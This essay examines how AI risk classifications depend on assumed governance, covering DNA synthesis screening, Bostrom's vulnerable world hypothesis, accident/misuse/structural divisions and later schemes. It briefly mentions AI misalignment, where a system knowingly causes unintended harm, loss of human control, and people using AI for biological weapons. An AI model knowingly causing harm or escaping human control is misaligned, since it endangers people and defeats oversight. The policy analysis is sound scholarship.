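# Governance baselines in AI risk classifications

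## Why the category of a risk can depend on institutions

A risk classification sorts possible harms into kinds. People who write safety rules rely on such classifications because harms of one kind tend to call for one kind of remedy, such as better engineering for a machine that fails or police work for a machine that criminals abuse. Governance means the laws, agencies, police forces, courts and treaties through which people steer what others do with a technology. The category a classifier gives an AI risk can depend on the institutions the classifier had in mind, so naming the risk and asking which institutions should deal with it are not entirely separate steps.

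Suppose a person asks an AI system for help in making a dangerous pathogen and gets some. The person then needs genetic material, which laboratories can order from companies that synthesize DNA. In one country, every such company checks orders against a list of dangerous sequences, verifies who is buying, and reports suspicious orders to the police, who act on them. There the event looks like a crime in preparation, with a culprit to arrest. In a second country, the companies ship whatever a customer orders, and the police would ignore any warning. The person, the AI system and its answer are the same, but it would be odd to blame the whole danger on this one person. Anyone else with the same aim would get just as far, so the event looks like a weakness of the society as a whole.

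The two countries in the example have real counterparts. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a new policy on screening synthetic DNA, which takes full effect in October 2027. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), companies that supply federally funded life-science labs must screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of a DNA strand), verify their customers and report suspicious orders. The screening services will also pass flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. The policy does not cover privately funded labs, companies or individuals. A supplier that serves both groups may screen everyone, but it is not required to. The two countries could therefore be two customers in the same city, one with a federally funded lab and the other with a privately funded one.

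Requests like the one to the AI system also occur in practice. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. Anthropic shared intelligence with authorities where it thought this appropriate. It also notes that the same biological knowledge can serve a weapon or a vaccine, and that sophisticated actors exploit this ambiguity. Some researchers may not even know what their work is for. Most of the thousands who worked for Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, believed that they were doing basic or defensive research. The first country is therefore harder to build than it sounds, because its police need warnings that distinguish attackers from vaccine researchers. The strength of an institution depends partly on whether its officers can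 make such distinctions.

A risk classification's *governance baseline* is the level of policing, regulation and international coordination that it assumes. The first country's baseline includes suppliers who screen and police who respond, while the second country's includes neither. A baseline can describe the world as it is, as it was when the author drew up the scheme, or as the author hopes it will become, and readers often have to work out which.

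A *governance counterfactual* is an imagined change in that level, with the technology held fixed, used to judge whether the harm would still occur. Moving the person in the example from the second country to the first is one. The technology is held fixed because, if the first country also had a less capable AI system and the attack failed there, nobody could tell whether the police or the weaker system had stopped it.

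Holding the technology fixed takes some judgment, though. The American policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that print DNA inside a lab, and requires them to block any job that an approved screener has not authorized. A machine with such a lock could count as a new technology or as the old technology under a new rule. For the counterfactual, it seems best to fix what people know how to build and vary the rules on what they may sell and switch on. Otherwise almost any effective regulation would count as a change in technology, leaving almost no regulation to vary in the counterfactual.

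### Governance within a state and between states

A state has police, regulators and courts that can compel the people inside it, but no one has comparable power over states. Two works apply this difference to dangerous technology. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue that the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse leaves out structural risk, which comes from the incentives and surroundings in which people make decisions.

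Bostrom describes two governance gaps. The domestic gap is a state's limited capacity to prevent any individual or small group from carrying out a highly illegal act. To close it, he says, prevention must be extremely reliable and must work on people whom no punishment would deter. The global gap is the limited capacity to solve the worst problems of the global commons and to secure cooperation between states where their vital security interests are at stake, even when a state has strong reasons to break an agreement or not to sign it.

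The best reason to distinguish the gap in policing within states from the gap in cooperation between them is that closing one can leave the other open. Bostrom imagines a state with surveillance good enough to enforce any environmental regulation it likes. That state still cannot halt severe global warming if too few other states adopt the regulation. A nuclear first strike is a starker example, because the state itself has the incentive to attack, so perfect control over its citizens is irrelevant. Conversely, even if every government signed a treaty against engineered pathogens, a state with no means of finding a lone attacker could not stop him.

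Zwetsloot and Dafoe also separate domestic from international governance, but they focus on a different part of the state, namely the legislatures, agencies and courts that create regulation and assign legal liability in ways that everyone knows about and, perhaps grudgingly, accepts. In their view, the main obstacle at home is that regulators lack resources and competence. Between countries, that obstacle remains, and there is also no overarching legitimate authority that could put even an ideal set of rules into effect. International relations scholars call this absence anarchy, in the literal sense of having no government. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations*, neorealists consider it the primary determinant of what happens in world politics. Even someone who doubts that anarchy explains so much can accept that regulators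 have no counterpart above the level of the state.

Bostrom's work and Zwetsloot and Dafoe's together suggest that "domestic governance" covers both stopping people who mean harm and making everyone else take enough care, and that the two need not go together. A country might have an excellent police force but a safety agency with only a handful of staff, or the reverse. Describing a governance baseline only as "strong" or "weak" therefore leaves open how good the policing is, how good the regulation is, and how far states can bind one another.

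In practice, the levels also overlap. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) examines how American rules on DNA screening are limited by American jurisdiction, while the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand pursue parallel efforts. She notes that conditions on access to the American market may spread screening abroad through economic incentives, without multilateral diplomacy. A foreign supplier that wanted American customers would start screening even if its own government had signed no agreement. The domestic rule would then have something like global reach, but it would still fall short of global governance in Bostrom's sense, because suppliers with no American customers would lack that incentive and nobody could compel a state that chose to shelter them.

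### Risk before and after safeguards

Risk managers in older industries distinguish *inherent risk*, the level of risk before any safeguards, from *residual risk*, the level that remains once safeguards are in place. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most mature safety-critical industries use these concepts to judge whether a system meets limits set in advance, and do so within a stable baseline. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Such a precise limit is useful only if the conditions in which aircraft fly stay much the same between assessments.

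The terms "inherent risk" and "residual risk" are widely used, but their meanings are not fully settled. The international standard vocabulary for the field, which India reissued as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), defines residual risk as the risk remaining after "risk treatment", meaning any process that modifies risk. It has no entry for inherent risk. *Inherently Confusing*, by the consultancy Risktec, finds that some practitioners use "inherent risk" to mean the risk with no safeguards, while others include existing safeguards and use "residual risk" for what is left after further improvements. Risktec advises defining both terms every time.

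Its main example is a worker on scaffolding. Inherent risk would ordinarily be the chance and consequences of a fall with no protection, and residual risk would account for the guardrail and harness. But guardrails are standard practice. If the available accident data come from scaffolding with guardrails, and the only open decision is whether to add a harness or a net, it can make sense to include the guardrail when assessing inherent risk. Doing so lowers the inherent risk without making the scaffolding any safer.

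An assessor cannot avoid choosing a baseline by assuming that there are no safeguards at all. The consultancy Risktec argues that it would be perverse to calculate the inherent risk of stored liquid fuel as though the tank did not exist and the fuel lay in a puddle on the floor. The assessor has to assume the tank is there, but it is then easy to forget that the calculation relies on it. If nobody has listed the tank as a safeguard, it may be poorly maintained and fail more often than the estimate allows.

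Police and regulators are in much the same position as the tank. Estimating an AI system's inherent risk by imagining a world without law would be strange, but an assessor who takes law enforcement for granted may never ask how well it works. The standard vocabulary does not resolve this, because a rule on DNA screening fits two of its definitions. The rule can be part of an organization's "external context", which includes the legal and regulatory environment from the local to the international level, or a "risk control", which includes any policy or condition that modifies risk. An AI company, which can neither pass nor repeal the rule, will probably treat it as context, while for the government that wrote it, the rule is a control.

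A hypothetical example illustrates how much institutions can affect a risk. Suppose that 100 people set out to make a pathogen with the help of an AI system, and that 40 would succeed if nobody tried to stop them. The AI company trains its system to refuse, which stops half of those who would otherwise succeed. DNA screening stops nine in ten, independently of the refusals.

| What the assessor takes as given | Safeguards that count | Inherent risk | Residual risk |
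|---|---|---|---|
| No institutions | Refusals and screening | 40 | 2 |
| Suppliers screen orders | Refusals | 4 | 2 |
| Suppliers do not screen | Refusals | 40 | 20 |

The first two rows describe the same world, but the inherent risk differs tenfold because it is counted differently. The third row describes a different world, where the residual risk also changes, so a company that measured a residual risk of 2 in a country with screening could not assume the same figure in a country without it. The company's own safeguard halves the risk in both of the last two rows, but it prevents 2 attacks in the second and 20 in the third. Neither the inherent nor the residual figure is very informative without a stated baseline. Marginal risk, the difference between a situation with a given AI model and a chosen comparison, depends even more obviously on such a choice.

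Historical evidence has the same problem. Risktec warns that when an assessor takes a frequency from past incidents, and the safeguards of the time were standard across the industry, the figure probably describes residual risk. The record of biological attacks also comes from societies that had police, so someone who uses it to measure the risk from the technology alone unknowingly includes the effect of policing in the baseline.

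### From the size of a risk to its category

The points above concern numbers, not the category of a risk. Burglary is rarer in a town with good locks, but it is still burglary. One could similarly argue that a request for help with a pathogen is misuse in both countries of the example, because the person means harm in both, and that weak institutions only make the misuse more likely to succeed.

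One objection is that the fault in the second country lies elsewhere. The standard vocabulary defines a vulnerability as the "intrinsic properties of something" that make it susceptible to a source of risk. What counts as a vulnerability therefore depends on what the "something" is. If it is the human body, which has no immunity to a new pathogen, better policing does not change the vulnerability. If it is a society, including its police and DNA suppliers, then a failure to screen is one of its intrinsic properties, and a reform can remove the vulnerability without any change in laboratory techniques.

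Ziosi and colleagues describe how regulators use risk classifications to decide more quickly which uses of an AI system to examine. The British approach classifies AI by sector, and the European Union's AI Act classifies it by level of risk. When the categories are poor, or a system is mistakenly classified as low-risk, regulators examine the wrong uses. This problem is worse for general-purpose AI, because companies deploy it across countries whose rules differ or do not yet exist. A category that made sense in a place where suppliers screen their orders can then guide decisions in places without such screening.

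Bostrom includes his assumption about institutions in the definition of his hypothesis. Zwetsloot and Dafoe sort risks partly by whose behavior would have to change to make the harm less likely, which may or may not depend on the institutions around the person or the machine. If the technology stays the same and only the assumed institutions change, a risk might move to another category, or it might stay in the same category and only become more or less likely.

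## The default that the vulnerable world hypothesis states openly

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, for beneficial technologies, and others have been various shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is, roughly, that the urn contains at least one. In his full statement, Bostrom adds the exception about institutions, writing that devastation becomes extremely likely "unless civilization sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". In a looser version, an exit would take preventive policing, global governance or both, to a degree without historical precedent. Preventive policing is a state's ability to detect and stop harmful acts before they happen.

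The hypothesis is therefore conditional. If technology reaches some future level while civilization is still in the default condition, the probability of devastation is close to one. Bostrom gives no figure for the probability once civilization has left that condition, and he points out that the hypothesis does not imply that civilization is doomed. Someone could accept it and still expect governments to change in time.

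"Devastation" means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 percent that lasts for over a decade. Fifteen percent of today's eight billion people is 1.2 billion. That share is more than double the combined share killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu. In the Great Depression, world GDP fell by an estimated 15 percent or less and mostly recovered within a few years.

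Bostrom sets the threshold for harm below human extinction or anything equally permanent, though he mentions a version of the hypothesis that uses the higher threshold. He chose the lower one by asking how bad things would have to be before the default condition was worse than the drastic changes needed to leave it. Even people who are very suspicious of surveillance, he reasons, would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. His threshold therefore depends on a judgment about how bad stronger institutions would be. A reader who values privacy or national sovereignty more highly might set it elsewhere.

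### What counts as the default condition

The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. The first is limited preventive policing within states, meaning that surveillance and interception cannot make it virtually impossible to carry out illegal acts, particularly those that more than 99 percent of the population strongly disfavors. The second is limited global governance, meaning that no mechanism reliably solves high-stakes coordination problems. The third is diverse motives. Many actors, both individuals and states, want things like money, power, status or comfort, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great personal sacrifice.

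These thresholds are demanding. A country with honest police and little crime still has limited preventive policing in Bostrom's sense, because "virtually impossible" is much stronger than "rare". The 99 percent refers to how many people object to an act, not how many refrain from it, which keeps contested behavior out of the standard. A state that could stop every attempt at mass murder but could not suppress an unpopular religion might well no longer meet this part of the condition.

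The standard for global governance is reliability, so a few successes do not meet it. Bostrom acknowledges that states successfully addressed ozone depletion through the Montreal Protocol. But decades of effort brought only limited nuclear disarmament, even though all sides accepted that the danger was real. The hypothesis does not require governance to be legitimate, so a single superpower could meet the standard by becoming dominant enough to impose emergency measures on everyone else.

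The diversity of motives describes people more than institutions, but it makes weak policing dangerous. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that no punishment would deter, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Without such people, a state that could not stop a lone attacker would have much less to fear.

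Civilization could in principle protect itself by restricting technological development, by narrowing the range of people's motives, or by building either of the two capacities it lacks, policing and global governance. Bostrom thinks the first two options hold only limited promise, so he concentrates on the two capacities.

Readers may confuse "anarchic" here with anarchy between states, as international relations scholars use the term. *Social Expansion versus Social Fragmentation* (2008) describes the security dilemma that usually results from anarchy between states, in which states arm themselves and join alliances to become safer but make other states less safe, which can lead to an arms race. In a note, Bostrom distinguishes his concept from this one. Anarchy in his sense is a matter of degree and exists among individuals as well as states. Even highly functional states that try to prevent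 rape and murder do not fully succeed, so some anarchy remains "at the bottom". Its consequences could be vastly greater if individuals gained much more destructive power.

A world government with today's police forces would end anarchy in the usual sense, but much of the semi-anarchic condition would remain. The condition comes in degrees, so there is no clear point at which civilization would leave it. Even slightly better policing would be a slight exit, which is why the hypothesis needs the word "sufficiently".

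### How the four types refer to the default

Bostrom divides civilizational vulnerabilities into four types. The wording of his definitions differs in one respect that is easy to miss.

| Type | Bostrom's example | Definition | Baseline in the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | A technology carries a hidden risk, so that its discovery leads by default to unintended devastation. | "Default outcome" only |
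| Type-1 | A nuclear bomb that anyone can make from glass, metal and a battery | A technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. | Semi-anarchic default condition |
| Type-2a | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker relatively safe | Powerful actors have the ability to devastate civilization and face incentives to use it. | Semi-anarchic default condition |
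| Type-2b | Global warming far worse than the real kind | A great many actors face incentives to do slight damage that adds up to devastation. | Semi-anarchic default condition |

Whether a technology creates a Type-1, Type-2a or Type-2b vulnerability depends on what would happen in the default condition, even if the real world has since left it. Suppose that anyone can make a deadly pathogen at home. A cheap and effective vaccine would close the vulnerability, in Bostrom's terms. A police force that intercepted every attempt would instead "stabilize" the world, but the vulnerability would remain, because the pathogen would be just as dangerous if the police stopped working. Improving real institutions therefore reduces the danger without changing its category, which depends on the institutions assumed in the definition.

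The distinction between closing a vulnerability and stabilizing the world is less clear than this example suggests. Bostrom uses "technology" to include institutional designs and organizational techniques, so a new method of policing might count as either.

Type-0 has a default too, but it is harder to identify. Bostrom explains in a note that such a disaster can happen without ill-intentioned actors, if normally responsible people go ahead after giving the new technology an ordinary amount of scrutiny. How much scrutiny is ordinary depends partly on safety agencies and the rules they enforce, which the three features of the default condition do not describe. A world with all three features could have superb safety inspectors or none. Inspectors might find the hidden risk in time, so the "default outcome" depends on an assumption about institutions that is not part of the semi-anarchic default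 condition.

Bostrom may have had a good reason to leave the condition out. He stipulates that a Type-0 disaster comes from bad luck rather than failed coordination, so the key actors would have gone ahead even if they had been adequately coordinated. Exiting the condition might therefore not save them. This does not contradict the hypothesis, which applies only to civilizations that have not exited, and Bostrom claims only that strong policing and global governance together would stabilize "most" vulnerabilities.

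### Whether anything could refute the hypothesis

Suppose that a civilization invents a cheap way to make a deadly pathogen. If it survives for centuries, a defender of the hypothesis could say that its institutions must have changed enough, and if it perishes, that they had not. Bostrom's account leaves some room for this because the change needed depends on the particular vulnerability. If "sufficiently exits" meant only "does enough to prevent devastation", few people would bother to deny the hypothesis, because it would mean only that some technology will devastate a civilization that does not do enough to prevent it.

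The hypothesis does have more content, because an exit has to consist of changes in policing, global governance or motives. A civilization would be a counterexample if vaccines and air filters kept it safe at every level of technology while its institutions stayed like today's. Bostrom's looser wording also requires institutions stronger than any in history, a standard that does not depend on the outcome. If a civilization developed every technology it could with police and treaties no stronger than those of the past, and survived, then either the hypothesis was false or the civilization was extraordinarily lucky. This is a sensible reading of "sufficiently", though the word alone does not require it.

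A counterexample of that kind would come too late to be useful. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, concludes that the hypothesis is not empirically testable in the usual sense, because it concerns all possible future technologies. Even someone who invented a cheap device that wiped out humanity would not have shown that the disaster was nearly inevitable. Nielsen adds that a technology's danger depends on its surroundings. Fire is easier to deal with when there are fire-resistant materials, fire brigades and laws, so testing one invention in isolation would show little.

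Bostrom seems right to reply that a statement nobody can test directly can still be more or less plausible given what people know. The histories of fire, nuclear weapons and pandemics are relevant evidence here. Bostrom presents the hypothesis mainly as a way to bring out important considerations and calls its truth an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

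Nielsen also observes that Bostrom defines the default condition mostly by what is absent. A medieval kingdom and a modern democracy both lack near-perfect preventive policing, so both can belong to a semi-anarchic world. As a governance baseline, the condition places institutions below a very high standard but doesn't specify how far below, which could be decisive for a particular technology.

Nielsen proposes a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that civilization is extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make its own extinction nearly inevitable, even in the default condition. He deliberately avoids simply negating Bostrom's claim, and treats the two as positions on a continuum. Bostrom's hypothesis also has a lower threshold for harm, so both could be true if some future technology were certain to kill a fifth of humanity and spare the rest. People who argue over whether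 the world is vulnerable or friendly may therefore disagree less than they think.

### Whether individuals are becoming more dangerous

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the danger is growing. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), he notes that many people in the technology industry believe guns, germs, computer hacking and the like are making it easier for small groups to do great damage, but he has yet to see a data series that shows such a trend. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who argued in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people now than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of weapon lethality that rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

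A reader of Hanson's post replied that thieves do not pay what a weapon cost to build. That is a fair point against measuring lethality per dollar, but it does not show that the missing trend exists. A better reply is that the hypothesis does not need a trend. Bostrom worries that a single invention could make mass destruction easy, and such an invention could arrive without any trend leading up to it.

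Nielsen uses an imaginary planet to show that a long record of safety can be poor evidence about what a new discovery will allow. The planet has a carbon dioxide atmosphere, and its sand consists of magnesium grains under a thin inert coating. Nobody there has seen a fire in centuries of history, because carbon dioxide normally puts fires out. Then somebody learns enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark. The magnesium burns hot enough to break down the carbon dioxide, which supplies more oxygen, and the fire spreads across the sands. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example does not depend on the details.

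Hanson's demand for data is a stronger objection to people who say that the world is already becoming more vulnerable. He recognizes that Bostrom does not say this. Evidence of such a trend would still make the hypothesis more credible, so the lack of it should count against the hypothesis, though perhaps only slightly.

### Whether leaving the condition would help

Hanson's other complaint is that Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks of stronger governance. Bostrom's reason is that they are already well known, but Hanson replies that anyone who searches the future for new benefits of governance should also search it for new drawbacks. He also applies the legal saying that bad cases make bad law. Some extreme but unlikely scenarios favor more governance and others favor less, and it may be very hard to weigh them against each other.

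He offers a scenario of the second kind in *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*. A person whose mood changes every month, and who would die in any month when it turned suicidal, needs about 1,000 safe months in a row to live to 83. If the monthly risk were one in a thousand, they would have about a 37 percent chance of living that long. Hanson thinks a central world power's risk would accumulate in the same way over a much longer period, whereas in a decentralized world other powers can replace one that destroys itself. A commenter objected that governments have safeguards against passing moods, since a new mood must last for years to win a majority in a legislature such as the US Congress. Such safeguards would lower the risk in each period, but even a very low risk adds up over a long enough future.

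Bostrom's best defense against the charge that he recommends a world government is that he claims less than that. He describes the hypothesis as one reason to favor stronger policing and global governance, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, and he doesn't judge whether the reasons in favor outweigh those against. This defense leaves open how to estimate that probability, which is Hanson's difficulty.

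The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* questions whether leaving the default condition is necessary. If every dangerous technology has an antidote, such as a vaccine for a pathogen, then faster and wider research can reduce risk, because the danger and its antidote are more likely to arrive close together. Suppose 100 inventions arrive in random order, one of them dangerous and another its antidote. If they arrive singly, the dangerous one comes first half the time. If they arrive in batches of ten, it comes in an earlier batch than its antidote about 45 percent of the time, and in two batches of fifty, about 25 percent. Research therefore has to be very wide to reduce the risk much. Faster research would also shorten the wait for a late antidote. All of this assumes that antidotes exist, and Bostrom suspects that there may be none for nuclear weapons.

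The same essay's more damaging objection is that a state able to prevent a disaster may not do so. Many states could tax carbon emissions or stop subsidizing fossil fuels but do not, because powerful groups gain from the present arrangement. A world state with similar politics might likewise fail to use its powers against a dangerous technology. It might also cause the kind of disaster it was meant to prevent. The essay argues that if 15 percent of the population resisted the world state, killing them could by itself be a catastrophe on the scale of Bostrom's threshold.

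This exposes a real weakness in the default condition, because Bostrom states its first two features in terms of capacity. He says that a civilization would already have left one dimension of the condition if it built an extremely effective system of preventive policing but did not initially use it to anything like its full extent. Yet such a system prevents nothing while it is unused. The reply has to rest on the word "sufficiently". An exit is sufficient only if it prevents the catastrophe, so an unused or abused capacity would not qualify. This reply saves the hypothesis but makes it depend even more on what "sufficiently" means.

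Some readers doubt that civilization could leave semi-anarchy. In the online discussion *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, one commenter argued that it is a stable equilibrium, because everyone outside a rising power would feel threatened and attack that power. Another had suggested a slow exit through many small decisions, but admitted to having no model of how this would happen without a friendly superintelligence. The same person added that people can improve global coordination without building a world government. Bostrom treats anarchy as a matter of degree, so such improvements would count as progress, though he warns that partial measures protect only against some scenarios and perhaps only for a time.

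### Control before an invention and after it

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that all three features of the default condition are relevant only after an invention exists. Police and treaties restrain people who might use a dangerous technology, while the process that produces such technologies is left to chance. Ćirković would rather have researchers map the possible technologies and the connections between them in advance, then steer away from the dangerous branches.

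Ćirković also finds the phrase "technological development continues" ambiguous. Development that avoided every black ball would still be development, but it would never reach the capabilities that the hypothesis predicts. Bostrom could answer that avoiding black balls is a way of restricting technology, an option he discusses at some length. He favors slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, and he includes regulating "development races" among the tasks of global governance. The default condition is therefore not quite as limited to what happens after a technology is invented as Ćirković suggests.

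His objection is strongest for Type-0, where the first use of a technology may do all the damage, leaving no later use to police. However, mapping black balls in order to avoid them is also hazardous because, as Bostrom notes, risk assessment can increase risk by generating dangerous information. Nielsen feels the scientific attraction of proving that a cheap route to catastrophe exists, but thinks scientists ought to resist that attraction.

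Ćirković also argues that the membership of the apocalyptic residual can change, because totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalize some of the people in it. More surveillance could therefore create more people who want to destroy civilization, so a change in policing would also change the distribution of motives. He hopes that preventing and reversing radicalization would shrink the residual.

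Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows even roughly how many attackers devastation would take. Suppose the number lies somewhere between one and a million, with each tenfold step equally likely. A residual of 10,000 people would then have about a 67 percent chance of being large enough to cause devastation, and a residual of 5,000 about a 62 percent chance. The same reasoning limits the harm from radicalization, since doubling the residual to 20,000 would raise the chance only to about 72 percent. If Bostrom's uncertainty is justified, the changes Ćirković hopes for and fears would both affect the risk less than they first appear to.

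## What the division into accidents, misuse and structure assumes

Bostrom included his assumption about institutions in his hypothesis, but people who divide AI risks into accidents and misuse, the prevailing approach by 2019, rarely state theirs. Readers have to infer it from the remedies these people propose. Zwetsloot and Dafoe make this fairly easy, since they object to the division largely because of the remedies it encourages.

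In this division, misuse risk is the possibility that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they intend harm. Someone might spread a fake video to disrupt politics, or turn a drone that recognizes its own targets into a flying bomb. Accident risk is the possibility of harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misunderstands its surroundings and crashes. Neither definition mentions police, courts or regulators, so the fake video would still count as misuse, and the crash as an accident, in a country without courts.

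Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that the misuse and accident views tend to cover only the last step in the causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong. Policy then concentrates on that step too. Their examples are ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment of the guilty to deter others. The aim is to change a malicious person's motives, incentives or access under the misuse view, and to make an engineer more patient, competent or cautious under the accident view. Either way, the hope is that changing one agent's behavior would make the harm much less likely.

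Their historical example has no such agent. On one prominent account, Europe's railroads helped cause the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, so states that mostly wanted to defend themselves had to decide quickly, without knowing what the others intended. Historians still debate how much the railroads contributed. But if the account is even partly right, the railroads contributed while working as their engineers intended and without anyone misusing them, so a code of ethics for railroad engineers would not have helped.

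### Remedies that need an enforcer

Punishment deters only if somebody notices the crime, identifies the culprit and can make an arrest. Suppose a swindler makes $10,000 from each phone call in which an AI system imitates a relative's voice, and the fine is $200,000. If the police trace one call in ten, the expected fine is $20,000 per call and the fraud loses money. If they trace only one in a hundred, under the same law and with the same AI system, the expected fine is $2,000 and the swindler gains an average of $8,000 per call.

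Restrictions on dangerous technology need someone to decide what is dangerous, check buyers and stop smugglers. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, worries about misuse had also started conversations about reviewing AI research before publication. Such a review offers no protection if the researcher can post the paper elsewhere.

Guidelines are a partial exception, because they can help people who want to behave well but don't know how, even if nobody enforces them. They will do little to stop someone who wants to cause harm, and intentional harm is the clearest case of misuse.

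A company can hire or train more careful engineers, but care takes time and can make a product look worse. Before Uber's fatal self-driving crash in 2018, for example, engineers under pressure had deliberately turned off the emergency brake. A cautious engineer in such a company needs an enforcer, such as a manager, a regulator or a court, to make caution worthwhile.

Still, someone who thinks in terms of accidents and misuse does not necessarily trust institutions. A person can call for more punishment because the police are ineffective and ought to improve. The problem may be neglect rather than trust, since people who hold these views tend to leave the enforcer out of the analysis and treat the quality of enforcement as a detail to settle later. That does little harm if enforcement is good everywhere, but more if a policymaker copies the remedy into a country where nobody can carry it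 out.

There is one better reason to suspect that the focus on a single agent relies on trust in existing institutions. Anyone who expects a large benefit from stopping one culprit must also expect that few others would take the culprit's place. That is reasonable in a society whose institutions already deter or intercept most would-be attackers, but much less so where thousands of people are free to try. The focus therefore fits a strong governance baseline better than a weak one, whether or not the people who adopt it have considered this.

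### Weak institutions in the structural view

Zwetsloot and Dafoe openly describe the weakness of regulators and the lack of any authority above states, so the suspicion of tacit trust doesn't fit the structural view. They say a new norm or institution for AI would need a sufficiently common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the lines, technical means to monitor those lines, and political means to punish violations credibly, and that even these would not guarantee success. A law against voice fraud would have the same requirements, but the list appears in their discussion of structure, where they do not expect the enforcer to exist already.

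Autonomous weapons illustrate the difference. The former American defense official Bob Work knew that AI systems in weapons could fail dangerously, but he thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons if its adversaries did and their machine speed put American forces at a disadvantage. Neither more cautious engineers nor better information about accidents would remove that pressure, since Work already had the information but lacked a way to bind the adversary.

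Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that rival nations have sometimes held off the destabilizing effects of new technologies, at least for a while, and give the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as examples. Bostrom mostly agrees about the historical record, but he asks for more than occasional success because a single failure might devastate civilization. Zwetsloot and Dafoe consider risks of many sizes, for which an institution that works some of the time is well worth having.

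The structural view is also meant as a perspective on all risks from AI, including those that at first look like accidents or misuse. It covers both how AI changes the situations in which people make decisions and how existing pressures, such as competition between companies, change what people do with AI. For instance, AI could make it easier to find another state's nuclear submarines, which could push even a defensive government to escalate early in a crisis. On this reading, a risk can both be misuse and have structural causes.

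In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kilian (2024) goes further and argues that most AI risks have structural underpinnings. He distinguishes structural causes that come before an AI hazard, AI systems that set off wider changes, and feedback loops between the two. A company that releases an unsafe model because it is racing its competitors belongs to the first group. His example of the second is the use of an AI system to design a biological weapon, which most other writers would classify as misuse. Kilian admits that it can be hard to tell which cause came first. A classification this broad keeps attention on institutions, but if almost every risk is structural, the label no longer helps anyone decide whether to respond with engineering, law enforcement or diplomacy.

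### Three later schemes

Google DeepMind, the AI company where Dafoe now works, published its own scheme in April 2025. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, cover only incidents serious enough to significantly harm humanity. They have in mind AI systems at least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They describe four areas of risk:

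- **Misuse:** a user intentionally instructs an AI system to cause harm, against the intent of the developer.
- **Misalignment:** the AI system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
- **Mistakes:** the AI system causes harm without knowing that its outputs would do so.
- **Structural risks:** many people, organizations or AI systems interact to cause a harm that a change in one person or one system would not have prevented.

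Shah and colleagues divide what Zwetsloot and Dafoe called accidents between misalignment and mistakes. They group risks by the kind of mitigation needed, and stress that the groups overlap and leave some risks out.

Governments commissioned a broader assessment after the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks from general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from fabricated information to a loss of human control. Systemic risks result from the widespread deployment of capable AI across society and the economy, and the report examines two of them, disruption of labor markets and threats to human autonomy. The European Union's AI Act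 uses "systemic risk" for large-scale harm from general-purpose models, so the phrase can refer to harm from a pathogen in the Act and to unemployment in the report.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI calls for a special kind of governance. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which were transformative but still "normal" in their sense. They consider accidents, arms races, misuse, misalignment, and non-catastrophic systemic harms such as inequality. They offer their view as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. This makes their governance baseline harder to identify, because a sentence about what regulators do can also be about what they should do.

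### Who catches misuse

Shah and colleagues state their baseline for misuse explicitly. They write that humanity has developed mature institutions against deliberate severe harm, including social norms, national and international law, police, armed forces and intelligence services. These institutions have significant gaps but are "fairly effective". They work by making an attack impossible, as when police intercept it, or unattractive, such as through the threat of prison.

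This sounds more optimistic than Bostrom's "limited" preventive policing, but a police force can be fairly effective without coming near his standard. The evidence is a more serious difficulty. Severe deliberate harm may be rare because few people want to cause it, because few are able to, or because institutions stop those who try. If lack of ability is the main reason, we can infer little from the historical record about how the police would cope once AI had supplied that ability.

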